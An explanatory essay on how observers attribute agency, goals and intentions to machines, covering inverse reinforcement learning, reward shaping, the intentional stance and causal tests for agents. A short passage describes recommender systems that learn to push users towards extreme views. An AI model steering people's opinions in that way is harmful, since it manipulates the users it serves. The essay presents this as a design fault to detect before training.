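| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
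| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |
| Changed goal, if agents may switch | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Changed goal, if agents may not switch | 64.49 | 92.14 | 1 trillion to 1 for a device |

For the straight path, M_d is e^(−18.16), or about 0.000000013, and M_g is e^(−11.31), or about 0.000012. The probability of agency is

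e^(−11.31) / (e^(−18.16) + e^(−11.31)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−6.85)) ≈ 0.999

The detour is nearly twice as long as necessary, but it still looks like the work of an agent because the balloon was hard to reach and a device would have been unlikely to get there.

The random path shows a weakness of comparing only two descriptions. The method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but only because the agent description scores slightly worse. An observer who assumed that all four moves were equally likely at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.63, which is better than either mixture.

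The last two rows describe the same path and differ only in the observer's assumptions. The triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards another. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, the first part of the path looks like a long series of mistakes. Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent switch goals at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), which changes the verdict from non-agent to agent.

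The verdict on circling also depends on the observer's assumptions, because the observer considered only the balloons as possible goals. A night guard who walks round a building every hour has a goal, but would look like a device by this method. An observer could add patrolling to the list of possible goals, but would have to think of it first.

These experiments also provide no independent answer about whether the triangle is an agent. An experimenter can dictate the triangle's moves in the simulator, so an agent-like path does not show that anything inside the triangle works out how to reach balloons. Orseau and colleagues would not regard this as a mistake, since they define agency by which description suits the behaviour. Their example is AlphaGo's policy network, which played Go well even without searching ahead. Describing its mechanism takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers,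 while "it wants to win" is a very short description. By the same standard, the trained can-collecting robot and its hand-programmed twin must get the same probability of agency if they leave the same record.

### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether the machine's internal states can consistently stand for the beliefs of a rational agent, rather than comparing descriptions. They assume that the observer knows how those states change. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the true state of the world and has to infer it from signals.

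The observer first imagines such a problem, with its own hidden states, signals and rewards, and then assigns each internal state of the machine a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for the hidden states. The interpretation must meet two conditions. When a signal moves the machine from one internal state to another, the new belief must be the one that Bayes' rule produces from the old belief and the signal. In every internal state, the machine's output must be the best action given that state's belief.

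Their worked example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer reads as its confidence that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. The machine outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0, so that the machine supposedly feels certain of state 2 and takes action 1. In the imagined problem, the world is then equally likely to move to either state. Signal 1 has a probability of 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. If signal 1 arrives, Bayes' rule gives

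(1/2 × 1/5) / (1/2 × 1/5 + 1/2 × 3/5) = 0.25

The machine's own update rule also takes it from 0 to 0.25 on that signal. Biehl and Virgo report that every other update matches. The mathematician Edward Sondik had already shown that switching actions at 0.1188 is optimal for this problem.

Such an interpretation can be consistent without being true. The machine's actual surroundings may be nothing like those in the imagined problem, and it never receives that problem's rewards. Biehl and Virgo accept this, because an agent can reason well from a wrong picture of the world. They call the machine and the decision problem together an agent, so the observer's interpretation is part of the agent.

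The conditions are also very strict. A robot that updated its beliefs approximately, or occasionally chose the second-best action, would fail them, and nearly all trained systems do both. *Agents and Devices* tolerates errors much better, as the 66-step detour shows. But Biehl and Virgo's approach can distinguish between two machines that behave identically but work differently, which is impossible from the outward record alone.

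### Why some goal always fits

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, return to outward behaviour, but they assume the observer knows the system's whole policy, including what it would do in response to inputs it has never received. This is far more than one record contains. The observer then imagines environments that include a success signal, which the system need not be able to see, and looks for one in which the policy makes at least one success as likely as possible. Every such environment is a permissible account of what the system believes and wants.

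A record of behaviour permits far too many accounts of a system as an agent. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some environment. The proof is simple because, for any such policy, one can imagine an environment where any departure from it permanently rules out success. Even Dennett's lectern, by staying still, would follow the only optimal policy in an environment where success requires never moving.

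In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which contains the proofs, McGregor and colleagues question whether anyone can in principle separate agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues propose. Their theorem shows that being the best policy for some goal is no sign of agency, but it is less damaging to a method that gives complicated goals less weight. An environment that punishes every departure from a given list of moves takes at least as long to describe as the list, so an observer using such a method gains nothing by explaining the moves that way. By contrast, the goal of reaching the magenta balloon takes few words to describe and rules out most paths. McGregor and colleagues themselves say that their framework lacks a measure of which interpretations are more useful, and that Dennett's account needs one.

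They also find that an observer cannot always update the attributed beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to the robot's sensor readings. Suppose a robot's first move has a 90% chance of success. If it succeeds, the robot is in room X, where only action A would bring another success. If it fails, the robot is in room Y, where only action B would bring one. The robot's sensors cannot tell the rooms apart. Under Bayes' rule, the observer would credit the robot with 90% confidence that it is in X, and so would expect A. But a robot that needs only one success should choose B, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. To make sense of that choice, the observer can credit the robot with beliefs that always assume it has not yet succeeded. The beliefs an observer can attribute to the robot therefore depend on the goal the observer has attributed to it.

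### Whether the stance needs a record

On Dennett's account, a system is an agent if the intentional stance would reliably predict its behaviour. This can be true of a system that has never run, just as sugar is soluble before anyone puts it in water. The account therefore does not imply that a system must act before anyone can know whether it is an agent.

Suppose an engineer writes a planner for the can-collecting robot, gives the robot a correct map of the office and checks the search procedure line by line. Before the robot has moved, the engineer can predict that it will go to the kitchen if its map shows ten cans there, and to the lobby if someone changes the map to show an empty kitchen. Anyone who treated the robot as wanting cans and believing its map would make the same predictions. If being predictable in this way is enough for agency, the robot is an agent before its first trip,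 and the engineer has good reason to think so.

Showing that agency can be recognised only from behaviour requires a further premise, that designers cannot tell in advance whether the intentional stance will work. This premise is false of the planner but largely true of a big neural network that has been trained but never used. The network's weights already determine what it would do in each situation, but its engineers usually cannot work this out by reading the weights, so they run the network. Before training, even the weights are not settled, and the engineers can at most predict what kind of policy the training will produce.

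Dennett did add that only the success of the intentional strategy can confirm that a system has beliefs. A sound calculation of what the planner will do is evidence that the strategy will succeed, even before anyone has seen its predictions come true. The calculation assumes that the robot's wheels turn and its map is right, and a trial run would test those assumptions. A manufacturer that has watched a thousand copies of the robot also has good evidence about the next one without watching it.

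The formal methods differ in how much they depend on a record of behaviour. With no record, *Agents and Devices* gives every system a probability of agency of one half, but its calculation would work equally well on a path that an engineer had predicted from the code. Biehl and Virgo's account requires the rules by which the machine's states change, which the programmer of a simple machine knows before it runs. McGregor and colleagues' account requires the complete policy, which no finite record can supply without further assumptions. So a designer who understands the program may be better placed to apply these last two accounts than someone who has only watched it run.

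### Whether the patterns are objective

Dennett held that the success of the intentional stance is an objective fact, even for someone who doesn't need the stance, such as the engineer who has the planner's code. Orseau and colleagues call their probability that a system is an agent subjective, because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases. McGregor and colleagues treat the stance as an optional perspective rather than an inherent property of the system.

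In the two rows about a change of goal, the observer who allowed for a switch described the path better than the one who ruled it out. Allowing for a switch improved the agent's score from 92.14 to 30.30, well below the device's 64.49, and moved the odds from a trillion to one against agency to 700 trillion to one in favour. These rows give the subjective view less support than they seem to, because the observer who ruled out switching had missed something about the path that the other observer found, much as Dennett's Martians missed the pattern in the stockbroker's order.

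The choice of weights is harder for a realist to explain away. Orseau and colleagues describe an ideal version of their method that considers every device a computer could simulate and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its description in bits. That description can include a general program for working out the best moves towards a goal. Describing an agent as a device then takes only a fixed number of extra bits, so the evidence for agency cannot keep growing as the record gets longer. They suggest also penalising devices for the time they take to compute. But agents would face no such penalty, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose reducing the weight of each goal from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). An observer cannot tell from the system's behaviour which of these penalties is right.

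The length of the record can also matter. Suppose a description of a robot's goal takes 20 bits and predicts each move with about 93% confidence, so that encoding each move takes a further 0.1 bits. A complete description of the robot's mechanism takes a million bits and predicts every move with certainty. If these are the only two descriptions, the goal gives the shorter account of the record for roughly the first ten million moves, and the mechanism gives the shorter account after that, even if the robot has not changed.

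A realist can accept this result and still hold that the short description's predictive success is objective. Whether the robot is better described as an agent or as a device depends on the record and on how the observer counts. But 20 bits are enough to predict its moves with 93% confidence, whether or not anyone has also written out the million-bit description of its mechanism, although the exact number of bits depends on the language of the description. The same 20 bits would also predict a second robot that collected cans in the same way but had completely different wiring, whereas the description of the mechanism would have to be rewritten from scratch.

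## What a record of behaviour leaves undecided

An observer's short description of a robot's goal can predict nearly every move the robot makes and still be wrong, because other goals may predict the same moves. The observer has also chosen which object to treat as the robot, and is assuming that the description will hold in untested situations.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

The least informative goal is to want nothing at all. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Let v be the discounted reward to expect from each state onwards if the system keeps to its policy. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state,

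P_π v ≥ P_a v for every action a

where P_π v is the average of v over the states the policy's own move may lead to, and P_a v is the same average for action a. If the reward is 0 everywhere, v is 0 everywhere and the condition reads 0 ≥ 0, so any policy passes. Amin and Singh add that no series of experiments can rule this reward out. A method that was sure to recognise an indifferent agent would get other agents wrong, because an indifferent agent might happen to behave exactly like one that wants something.

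An observer could simply refuse to consider the zero reward, but the remaining candidates include rewards that look nothing alike. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that a designer can add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from state s to state s′ without changing which policy is best. Φ (phi), called the potential, can be any function that gives a number to each state.

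Suppose the can-collecting robot works in a lobby, a corridor and a kitchen, arranged in a row in that order. At each step it moves left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. It earns 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen, where there is always another can, and γ is 0.9. The corridor is then given a potential of 10 and the other rooms 0. Entering the corridor now adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward, and leaving it adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. In the last two columns, the value of a step is its reward plus the discounted value of the best moves afterwards.

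| Step | Original reward | Altered reward | Original value | Altered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby, into the wall | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Lobby to corridor | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Corridor to lobby | 0 | −10 | 8.1 | −1.9 |
| Corridor to kitchen | 1 | −9 | 10 | 0 |
| Kitchen to corridor | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Kitchen, into the wall | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

In each room the better move is still better by the same margin, which is 0.9 in the lobby, 1.9 in the corridor and 1 in the kitchen. The margins don't change because the additions to the rewards cancel along any route. The robot gains γΦ for entering a room and loses Φ for leaving it, and if it leaves one step later, discounting reduces that loss to γΦ. Only −Φ for the starting room remains, and it is the same for every plan. Yet anyone who read only the altered rewards would think the robot had a strong preference for staying in corridors.

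Designers use this formula to add rewards that speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, rescaling the whole reward is the only other change guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

Which reward is the true one matters even if both predict the same moves. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why with a point the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. People's decision rules change when their circumstances do, so a description that fits their present behaviour may fail after a reform. The same is true of the robot. If γ fell to 0.5, a robot with the original reward would still go to the kitchen and stay there. With the altered reward it would shuttle between the kitchen and the corridor, because each gain of 9 would be followed a step later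 by a loss of 9 that counts only half as much. Shuttling would be worth 6 to it and staying would be worth 2.

### What other environments reveal

Cao and colleagues study an agent that chooses better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. The observer knows the agent's policy π, its discount rate, how the environment works and how noisy the choices are, which λ measures. Even then, for any value function v that the observer cares to invent, exactly one reward function f produces both that policy and those values:

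f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

The last two terms are the shaping formula again, with Φ = −v. The three rooms have six unknown rewards, one for each move in each room. The policy gives only three independent values, the probability of moving right in each room, so three numbers remain free.

A second set of observations usually removes this freedom. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover a reward up to a constant from two agents that share it but have different discount rates or act in sufficiently different environments. Rearranging the rooms, however, would never separate the two rewards in the table, because shaping preserves the best choices in any layout. Cao and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the reward depends only on where the agent is and what it does there, not on where the action leads. The observer can't derive this assumption from the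 behaviour.

Amin and Singh assume that each state has its own reward, and describe an agent that always takes the shortest route through a maze to a place x. If one of the shortest routes passes through another place, y, the agent takes that one. This behaviour could mean that only x is rewarding, or that y is rewarding too, but less so. Moving the walls shows which is true. In a further maze, the agent prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent collects the reward at every step it remains there, y must be worth more than 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of what x is worth.

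An experimenter who could build any environment could measure every reward by offering the agent choices. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs. In each other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying put and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. By changing the odds to halve the range of possible values each time, the experimenter can place that state's reward within a thousandth of the full range after ten choices. A single maze reveals far less, and in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid where the largest reward was 10, the best method that used only one maze still misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5.

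Real observers seldom get to choose the tasks they learn from. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a program that acts for a person in one task after another, such as a self-driving car that has to park without boxing in its neighbours. If the program picks the tasks, it can identify the person's underlying reward quickly. If somebody else picks them, the same task might recur forever, and the program would learn nothing new. Amin and colleagues can then guarantee only a limit on how often the program will choose badly enough to surprise the person. That guarantee may be all an assistant needs, but it leaves the person's goal undetermined.

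### Telling mistakes from preferences

All these results assume that the agent chooses the best action or errs only at random, but people err systematically. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they bid for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An observer can't work out from a bid how much someone likes chocolate without knowing how far the digits swayed the bidder.

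Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore divide an agent into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the result, p(R). Very different pairs could lie behind the robot's habit of going to the kitchen and staying there:

- The robot wants cans and plans well.
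- It wants to avoid cans and plans as badly as possible.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces this policy whatever the reward.
- It wants, at each moment, to make exactly the move it makes, and never looks further ahead.

Watching the robot for longer cannot distinguish these explanations, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows its complete policy. Watching it in other offices may not help either, because a planner that works against whatever reward it is given, if given the reverse of the sensible robot's reward, would do what the sensible robot does in any office.

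The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, which here means the pair that the shortest computer program can produce. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this fails in any reasonable programming language. Turning a pair into its opposite takes two minus signs, so wanting cans and hating them are about equally simple explanations. The last two pairs on the list need little more than a copy of the policy. No pair can be much simpler than these two, because applying any pair's planner to its reward produces the policy, so every pair must contain the policy at least implicitly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that the pair most people would accept for a human being is more complicated, because it must also specify when and how far the person goes wrong.

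Simplicity counts against contrived goals, such as one that punishes every departure from a list of moves, only if we assume that the agent plans well. If we also leave open how well it plans, a bare list of its moves becomes one of the best explanations available.

People nevertheless agree fairly often about what others want and where they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as sensible, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. *Agents and Devices* makes an assumption of this kind by defining agents as systems that approximately maximise a reward.

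### What counts as the agent

An observer who asks what the robot wants has already decided that the robot, and not its left wheel or the whole office, is the thing that might want something. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, make this the first of three conditions for agency:

- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its environment.
- **Asymmetry:** it is a source of activity in that environment, and does more than undergo what happens there.
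- **Normativity:** it regulates its activity according to some goal or norm.

The first condition is strict because it requires the agent to create its own boundary. A table, pen, computer and lamp count as one workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think robots usually get their unity in a similar way, from a body that holds the parts together and a standard of performance that suits the designer. The second condition is difficult to state. A gliding bird seems to be doing something even though it supplies very little of the energy, so defining an agent as whatever supplies the energy for what it does seems too narrow.

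In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) build on this account but treat adaptation as a separate condition, which makes four: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting to what happens. They argue that checking each condition first requires a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

A thermostat's boundary could enclose the box on the wall, the box and the boiler, or both of these and the resident who sets the dial. Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal description, and *Discovering Agents* says its own test depends on this choice. Even a broken thermostat that always calls for 20 degrees could have the goal of calling for 20 degrees, so an observer needs some principle for dismissing that goal as meaningless. A working thermostat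 responds when the room cools, which counts as adapting if any change of output is enough, but not if its rule for responding has to change.

The choice of boundary matters more for a language model that has tools and memory. Suppose a company uses one to maintain software. On Monday the model tries to run a test, fails because a setting is wrong, finds the right setting and saves a note about it. On Tuesday it reads the note and runs the test correctly on the first try, although its weights have not changed.

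| | The weights | The whole program | A team of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes in | The text so far | Requests, files and error messages | Projects from customers |
| What goes out | Probabilities for the next word | Commands and edited files | Finished software |
| Notes saved on Monday | Outside, and part of Tuesday's text | Inside | Inside, and open to every copy |
| Learned from Monday's failure | No | Yes | Yes |

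The goal can also depend on where the boundary is drawn. If one copy writes code and another only tries to break it, an observer who watched only the second might think it wanted the project to fail. Abel and colleagues mention a similar problem with simpler learners. One can draw the boundary around a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the computer scientist Nan Jiang has shown that even the optimal policy can depend on that choice.

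### Whether the choice of frame is arbitrary

A verdict about agency can depend on a frame without being a matter of taste, even though Abel and colleagues describe the choices that make up a frame as arbitrary. A passenger walking along a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both are facts. The comparison makes agency look a little better defined than it is, because physics has a rule for converting one speed into the other. Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of their frames and a formal proof of their claim to later work.

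A device's response to a change in its surroundings does not depend on the observer's frame. If someone holds a lit match under a working thermostat, the boiler switches off, but a match under the broken one has no effect. An observer who counts any steady output as a goal will call both devices goal-directed, and another may call neither an agent, but both will have to admit that only one device responds to heat. The frame determines only whether that response counts as agency.

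Some frames are also better than others. Treating the thermostat and boiler as one unit helps to predict the gas bill, while treating the thermostat and a neighbour's bicycle as one unit doesn't help to predict anything more than treating them separately. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing frames, in the spirit of Dennett, though they think it unclear which principles are defensible. Their argument shows that most systems have at least two plausible frames, but not that all frames are equally plausible, so "arbitrary" seems too strong a word for the remaining choice. Someone can say without contradiction that the weights did not learn from Monday's failure and that the whole program did.

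Barandiaran and colleagues would not be satisfied with this. They argue that if an observer has to draw the agent's boundary, a further observer has to draw the first observer's boundary, and so on without end. In their view, only something that draws its own boundary, as an organism does, can stop the regress. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still bases agency on a system's self-maintaining organisation.

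The regress is less serious than it looks. A boundary divides things into inside and outside, and what crosses it doesn't depend on whether anyone has chosen to look there. Self-maintenance is more useful as a reason to prefer one boundary to another. A cell dies if it loses its membrane, so a biologist has good grounds for drawing the line there and not through the middle of the cell. An observer has no such grounds with a language model, because engineers keep its computers running and can merge two copies' notes or break up a team overnight. There may be no single right answer to how many agents the company is running, even if there is one for animals such as cats.

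### When circumstances change

Suppose the observer has settled on a boundary and found a goal that fits. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objects that the intentional stance makes useful predictions only for someone who already knows which goals a system is likely to have. Bayes' rule shows why. Imagine that every can has always been in the kitchen. One hypothesis is that the robot wants cans, and the other is that it wants to be in the kitchen. If both give each of its first thousand trips the same probability, q, then

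P(cans | record) / P(kitchen | record) = [P(cans) / P(kitchen)] × [q¹⁰⁰⁰ / q¹⁰⁰⁰]

The last fraction is 1, so someone who started at four to one in favour of cans is still at four to one after a thousand trips, and would be after a million. If the robot were a human cleaner, the same person would have started at much longer odds, since people rarely care about kitchens for their own sake. Nobody has comparable experience with a neural network of a trillion parameters. Ngo adds that whether ideas about human goals apply to such systems is the question a theory of agency should answer.

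Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, makes a related objection. If being an agent just means being reliably predictable by the intentional strategy, then to call a system an agent is to say that the strategy works on it, without explaining why. The strategy's success so far gives no reason to expect it to work in very different circumstances. This matters especially for arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, because they rely on predictions of behaviour that nobody has yet seen. Shah thinks these arguments need other support, such as knowledge of how a system works inside, trends across earlier systems, or evidence about what kinds of system the training tends to produce.

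A defender of Dennett can reply that the definition already covers circumstances nobody has observed. If so, anyone who calls the robot an agent is claiming more than the record supports, and will need the kinds of evidence Shah lists to justify the claim. The objection is therefore strongest against someone whose only evidence is the record.

### What a designer can add

A designer has more information than a record of behaviour provides. The designer decided what the system receives and what it can do, which provides a sensible first boundary around the system. That boundary no longer applies once someone, often a customer, gives the system a memory or sets twenty copies to work together.

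The designer also knows the reward, which makes some of Armstrong and Mindermann's alternatives implausible. Training made the robot more likely to repeat whatever brought it cans. It is very unlikely that training did this by making the robot dislike cans and consistently act against its own wishes.

But knowing the reward may not reveal what the robot wants, as the three-room example shows. Suppose engineers train one robot on the original reward and another on the altered one until both have learned the best policy. The two robots then behave identically. If they are Q-learners, an engineer can still tell them apart by reading their stored values, because the step from corridor to kitchen is worth 10 in one and 0 in the other. If they store only a policy, there may be no difference between them. It would then be odd to insist that one of them wants to be in corridors on the basis of a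 reward table that neither robot contains.

Knowledge of the training data helps most with new circumstances. A designer who knows that every can in training was in the kitchen also knows that the robot's behaviour so far doesn't show whether it wants cans or the kitchen. The data don't settle what the robot will do with a can in the lobby, but the designer can put one there to find out. An observer who first met the robot after training might not realise that a can in the lobby was new to it. With a large language model, even identifying new circumstances is difficult, because no one has read all the text it learned from.

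The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg thought that builders had a general advantage over observers. His book *Vehicles* describes imaginary machines with very simple mechanisms. In one, each of two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side, and brighter light makes the wheel turn faster. The machine swings towards a lamp and speeds up as it gets closer, so an onlooker might well call it aggressive. According to *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a web page about a simulator for these machines, others seem to show love, foresight and even optimism. In a review of the book, Shalizi points out that all of them could be built, and that engineers made very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s.

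Braitenberg's "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" holds that it is much easier to build a mechanism that behaves in a certain way than to work out the mechanism from the behaviour. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* quotes his warning that people who analyse a mechanism also tend to overestimate its complexity. Under this law, a mechanism's designer has an advantage, but nobody designed the mechanism that training produces in a large neural network, so even its engineers have to analyse it to find out how it chooses its actions.

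## Testing for agency by changing what actions lead to

Engineers who cannot read a network's goals from its weights can still run informative experiments on it, such as changing what its actions lead to and seeing whether it starts to act differently. Suppose a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. If someone widened the pipe, the rock would stay the same size and water would flow past it. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become less willing to pay.

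*Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. This definition applies even when there is little behaviour to observe. If a system makes a single choice between two options, an experimenter can still find out whether it would choose differently if the options had different effects. *Agents and Devices* instead uses a test that depends on finding a goal that gives a shorter description of what the system does, and a single choice between two options is already too simple to describe more briefly.

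### A mouse on ice

The method uses causal graphs, in which arrows between variables run from cause to effect. In an intervention, the experimenter sets one variable from outside and observes which others change. Hosing a pavement makes it wet without making rain more likely, so the arrow runs from rain to wetness, not the reverse.

*Discovering Agents* gives the example of a mouse that stands on the middle one of three icy squares and goes left or right. Its choice, D, affects its new position, X, which affects whether it gets cheese, U. The mouse has a probability p = 0.75 of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore brings cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

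Each of these variables also has a mechanism, which determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. Pushing the mouse to the left once is an intervention on D. Moving the cheese for many rounds, so that the mouse can learn where it now is, is an intervention on the mechanism of U. If the mouse always learns the best policy, such interventions have these effects:

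| p | q | Chance of cheese if it goes right | If it goes left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

The policy responds to both p and q, so the graph needs arrows from those two mechanisms to the policy. Causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't affect one another. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) allow such links and call this crucial in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, a short summary of their method.

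Two further experiments test what the mouse is trying to get. In one, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The graph has no link from the cheese to anything else that the experimenter could cut in the same way, and the mouse goes on adapting to where the cheese is. In the other experiment, the mouse lands on a random side whichever way it chooses. If it still changed direction whenever the cheese moved, it could not be doing so to get the cheese.

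An arrow between mechanisms is terminal if it remains after the first kind of cut but disappears after the second. Here the only terminal arrow runs from q to the mouse's policy, so the method labels D as a decision and U as the utility it serves. An experimenter could discover this without knowing what any of the variables were, by testing every pair in turn while holding the others fixed.

### Two agents in one learner

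Many reinforcement learners have a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which uses those estimates to choose an action. Suppose the can-collecting robot works this way and makes one choice, between going to the kitchen, where there are ten cans, and the lobby, where there are five. The critic estimates a reward of 10 for the kitchen and 5 for the lobby, so the actor chooses the kitchen.

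Now someone permanently empties the kitchen. Once the critic learns this, its estimate for the kitchen falls to 0 and the actor chooses the lobby. But if an experimenter holds the critic's estimates at 10 and 5, the actor keeps choosing the kitchen. Only the critic responds directly to what the kitchen contains. *Discovering Agents* therefore finds two agents in such a learner. The actor's utility is Y, the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward, so it is highest when Y equals R.

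Paul Christiano had pointed out that a reasonable-looking diagram of this learner treats only the critic as an agent. Anyone who relied on that diagram would conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence its surroundings, since the critic only needs accurate estimates. That conclusion is wrong, because the learner as a whole goes wherever the reward is. A modeller who leaves out the critic and keeps only the action, its result and the reward will find a single agent that seeks reward. Both diagrams are accurate at their own level of detail, so the number of agents depends partly on the choice of variables.

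### Before there is anything to test

An engineer can work out these conclusions from the robot's design, without building it. The planner with a supplied map also passes the test before its first trip, since its code shows that it would adapt to a different map.

Such reasoning can also expose a design fault. Systems that recommend content may learn to push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing anyone's opinions. *Discovering Agents* points out that the proposal's safety depends on where the model comes from. If designers fit it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, and through it the system's policy. The system may then still influence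 people's opinions in a goal-directed way. Designers can discover this before training the system by drawing a diagram of the mechanisms.

However, the proof that the method finds the right graph assumes idealised agents that choose the best policy after every intervention. Training often falls short of the best policy. The proof also assumes that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. One failure that *Discovering Agents* reports is that the method counts a person and a robot assistant as one agent if they share the same utility.

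### When the policy is frozen

A robot with a frozen policy keeps walking to the kitchen after someone empties it, so by the causal definition it is not an agent. *Discovering Agents* accepts this and treats the training process as the agent, because training in an office with an empty kitchen would have produced a different policy. Similarly, it counts a thermostat and the process that created it as an agent together. If someone rebuilt a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would behave as before, but designers who knew about the change would have made a different thermostat.

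Butlin reaches almost the opposite verdicts, counting the frozen robot as an agent but not the planner. Biehl and Virgo instead test whether a finished machine's internal states can stand for beliefs, so their answer is the same whether an engineer or an accident produced the machine.

It makes sense to consider how a system came about, because simple systems owe much of their apparent purpose to whatever made them. But a test that includes the maker is very easy to pass. A carpenter would have built a chair differently if people's knees bent the other way, so the carpenter and the chair pass together, although the chair does none of the adapting. The hand-programmed robot passes with its programmer in the same way. For the trained robot, the test identifies training as the agent and reward as its utility, which the designer already knew. The test does not determine what the frozen policy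 pursues.

A model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour. A language model that controls a heater could read a message saying that the heater now cools the room, and then give the opposite command. Its policy is the same if "policy" means the rule that turns everything it reads into commands, but different if "policy" means how it responds to a cold room.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes a related objection to the causal method. In its version of the mouse example, the mouse sees where the cheese is in each round, so the cheese's position is an ordinary variable and a modeller can draw the graph without any mechanisms. The method finds no agent in that graph, even if the mouse follows the cheese every time. It does find one if the modeller labels the same variables as mechanisms. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by stating which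 changes they expect a system to adapt to and how it will learn of them.

### What an agent intends

A similar experiment can show what an agent is trying to bring about. Alice waters her plants, but she would not if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow by watering them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives two definitions of intention based on this idea.

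Their subjective definition uses the agent's own model of the world and its own utility function, U. Let π be its policy, π̂ some policy it could have followed instead, and Y an outcome of π. The agent intends Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

so that π̂ would have been at least as good if Y were certain. Y can also be a set of outcomes, for an agent with several reasons, but it must not include anything unnecessary.

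Suppose the can-collecting robot can either go to the kitchen and collect ten cans, scratching the floor on the way, or stay on its charger and collect none. If it were certain to get ten cans either way, staying would be worth 10, as much as going, so the robot intends to get the cans. If only the scratches were certain either way, staying would still be worth 0, so the scratches are a side effect.

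An observer seldom knows a machine's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition depends only on whether the agent changes its policy when an experimenter makes the outcome certain. They prove that the two definitions agree if two conditions hold. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it chooses a best policy after every intervention, and it must prefer π to π̂ only if π is strictly better.

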